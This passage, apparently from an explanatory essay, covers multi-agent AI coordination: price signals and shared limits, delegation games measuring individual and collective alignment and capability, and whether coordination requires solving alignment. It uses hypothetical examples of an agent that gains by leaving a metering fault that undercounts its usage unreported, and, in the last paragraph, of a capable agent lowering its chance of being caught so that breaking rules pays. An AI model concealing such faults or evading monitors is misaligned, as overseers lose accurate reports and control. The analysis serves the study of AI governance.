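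The signal can also fail to keep use within the limit if the meter is wrong. Suppose the meter records only half of agent 3's use, and agent 3 pays only for that half. Agent 3 takes its maximum of 10 units, and the meter shows 5. The price settles at 0.43, and the other agents take 2.33 and 4.67. The metered total is 12, but true use is 17. A second meter at the source would reveal the error, and checking a meter is generally easier than checking every agent's motives. Shared goals do have an advantage here, because an agent that wanted the limit to hold would report the fault, while agent 3 gains by not reporting it.

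### A goal that nobody chose

A critic could object that agents guided by signals still have a common goal, only an implicit one. Kelly and colleagues proved their scheme stable by finding one quantity that all the senders' adjustments increase, and researchers later worked out the value functions that internet protocols implicitly maximise. A system of prices may therefore behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of values that nobody chose.

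The weights can be unexpected. When all three agents foresaw their influence on the price, they settled at 2.52, 4.16 and 5.32 units. This division would be the best possible if each unit of agent 1's value counted about 1.4 times as much as a unit of agent 3's. The difference arose because agent 3 held back more, not because anyone decided to favour agent 1.

Whether this counts as a goal depends on who holds it:

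- Agents hold the goal in a team. If the meter failed and the price fell to zero, they would still try to keep to 2, 4 and 6.
- A designer holds the goal when agents only follow local incentives. If the meter failed, the agents would take 10 units each, but the designer would have a reason to repair it. The loss function in Mechanism-Based Intelligence is a goal of this kind.
- Only an analyst's description contains the goal when someone infers it from behaviour. The value function inferred for TCP Reno explains the senders' rates, but no sender tries to increase it and no engineer set out to maximise it.

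Agents will not seek new ways to increase a function that exists only in an analyst's description. This matters if the worry is that a powerful group of agents will pursue one aim by every available means, but it does not help those whom the implied weights disadvantage, such as Reno senders with long round-trip times, who receive less capacity. Designers can address this part of the objection by calculating the implied weights and letting the people affected dispute them. Some systems may have no such weights to calculate. For instance, when senders react to different measures of congestion, their equilibrium need not maximise total value.

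### Agents that serve their principals faithfully

Good agents for every principal do not guarantee a good joint result. Sourbut and colleagues study this problem through delegation games, in which each principal leaves all decisions to one agent. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and another for each principal. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a road along the beach:

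| Car 1, car 2 | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and cause congestion. The passengers receive 2 and 3, although they could have had 4 and 6.

Sourbut and colleagues separate the possible causes of such a failure into four measures, each running from 0 to 1. Applying their formulas to the two cars on the motorway gives these values:

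| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 0.24 and 0.90 |
| Individual capability | The agent's payoff with the worst and best it could have achieved, given what the others did | 1 and 1 |
| Collective alignment | The agents' preferences with those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | The agents' total with their worst equilibrium and the best possible total | 0 |

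To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put the two sets of payoffs on a common scale, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten or adding a constant does not change what it prefers. In their experiments, they subtract the average payoff and divide by the overall size of what remains. Alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two rescaled sets, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

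The four measures are independent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that if any three are held fixed, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. They also prove that even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, the only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost none of what they could have gained.

The running example shows how this can happen with a shared limit. Suppose again that each unit above 12 does damage worth 0.6, which the three principals share equally. Each agent does the best it can for its own principal, and the agents take 5, 10 and 10 units, as in the opening section.

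| Principal | Payoff at 5, 10 and 10 | Payoff at 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 4.31 | 5.38 |

All three principals are worse off than under the best division, although no agent has betrayed its principal or made a mistake. More faithful agents would not help, but a charge of 0.4 per excess unit would, because each agent would then face the full damage of 0.6.

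Agents with nearly identical preferences may still reach a bad outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both agents receive that number. Otherwise, the agent who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. The agents agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, with a collective alignment of about 0.91. But each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the loss approaches the whole range of possible payoffs.

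Perfect alignment and perfect cooperation do not determine how much weight each principal gets. Tripling all of agent 1's payoffs leaves its preferences identical to its principal's. But agents that cooperate to maximise the sum of their own payoffs will then choose 4.5, 3 and 4.5 units, which gives the principals a total value of 8.21 instead of 8.84. No other division would help one principal without hurting another, but the total is guaranteed to be as high as possible only if every agent's payoffs are its principal's scaled by the same factor.

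The main theorem combines these effects in an upper bound on the principals' loss compared with the best average payoff:

loss ≤ misalignment + r × (individual errors + poor cooperation) + unequal scaling

Here each term is the loss from that cause, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, so the principals may lose less. In some games, even small individual errors can bring the agents close to the worst possible result.

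In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time while keeping the others at 0.9, generating 25 random games of about ten outcomes for each setting. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The bounds were looser in larger games. In a further test on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was much easier to estimate from limited observations than capability, because an observer rarely sees what the agents could have achieved. None of the tests involved real AI systems, and the model excludes principals who act for themselves or share an agent.

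The car example also shows that we can learn little about agents' aims from the fact that they keep to a limit. Suppose a rule allows only one car on each road. The cars can obey it in two ways, and their own payoffs add up to 8 either way, but the passengers' payoffs add up to 6 if car 1 takes the motorway and 10 if it takes the beach road. A device that counts cars would record perfect compliance in both cases. Similarly, if agent 3 pays for 6 units of computing, the meter will show the same figure whether the agent uses them for medical research or for fraud.

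### Coordination and alignment

*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* disputes the more ambitious claim that advanced AI systems will have to solve the open problems of alignment in order to coordinate with one another. Alignment here means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. The two unsolved problems the post identifies are shaping what a new mind ends up wanting and overseeing a mind more capable than oneself.

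It argues that AI systems can gain nearly all the benefits of coordination without facing either problem. An AI that delegates work to copies of itself is at least as capable as each copy, so ordinary oversight should be enough. Independent AIs can rely on reputation and law, as people with conflicting goals do. They may also have tools that people lack, such as cryptographic proof of what code another agent is running, or logs of everything it has done. These tools address incentives, verification and security, but they don't explain how training gives a system its aims.

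The exception is an AI that builds a successor more capable than itself. The post argues that even then, only an AI with stable goals that it wants to preserve would have a reason to solve alignment. An AI that only follows instructions could build the successor without caring what goals the successor had. According to the post, it is highly uncertain how likely such systems are.

The four measures in delegation games are independent, so agents can become better at cooperating without becoming more faithful to their principals. This supports the general point. The post's confidence in ordinary oversight is harder to justify, because a supervisor as capable as any single copy may still be unable to follow what a thousand copies do together.

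One reason to govern the whole system is that an agent's aims are hard to know. People live safely among strangers whose motives they can't inspect, partly because laws and penalties make many kinds of harm unprofitable. *Institutional AI* applies this reasoning to AI agents. Rules for the whole system can also cover agents whose developers never agreed on what good aims are, and can prevent the failures that arise among faithful agents.

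These arguments are compatible as long as nobody treats compliance as proof of good aims. They differ on how much protection rules can offer if the aims are bad. Rules can miss harm that no meter records, such as the fraud committed with 6 units of properly purchased computing. Penalties also work only on agents that expect to be caught. Suppose an agent gains 5 by breaking a rule and pays a fine of 10 if caught. It has a reason to obey if the chance of being caught is above one half, so the fine is sufficient if monitors catch 80 percent of violations. A more capable agent that can reduce that chance to 30 percent would gain 2 on average by breaking the rule, and only a larger fine, better monitoring or its own aims would stop it.
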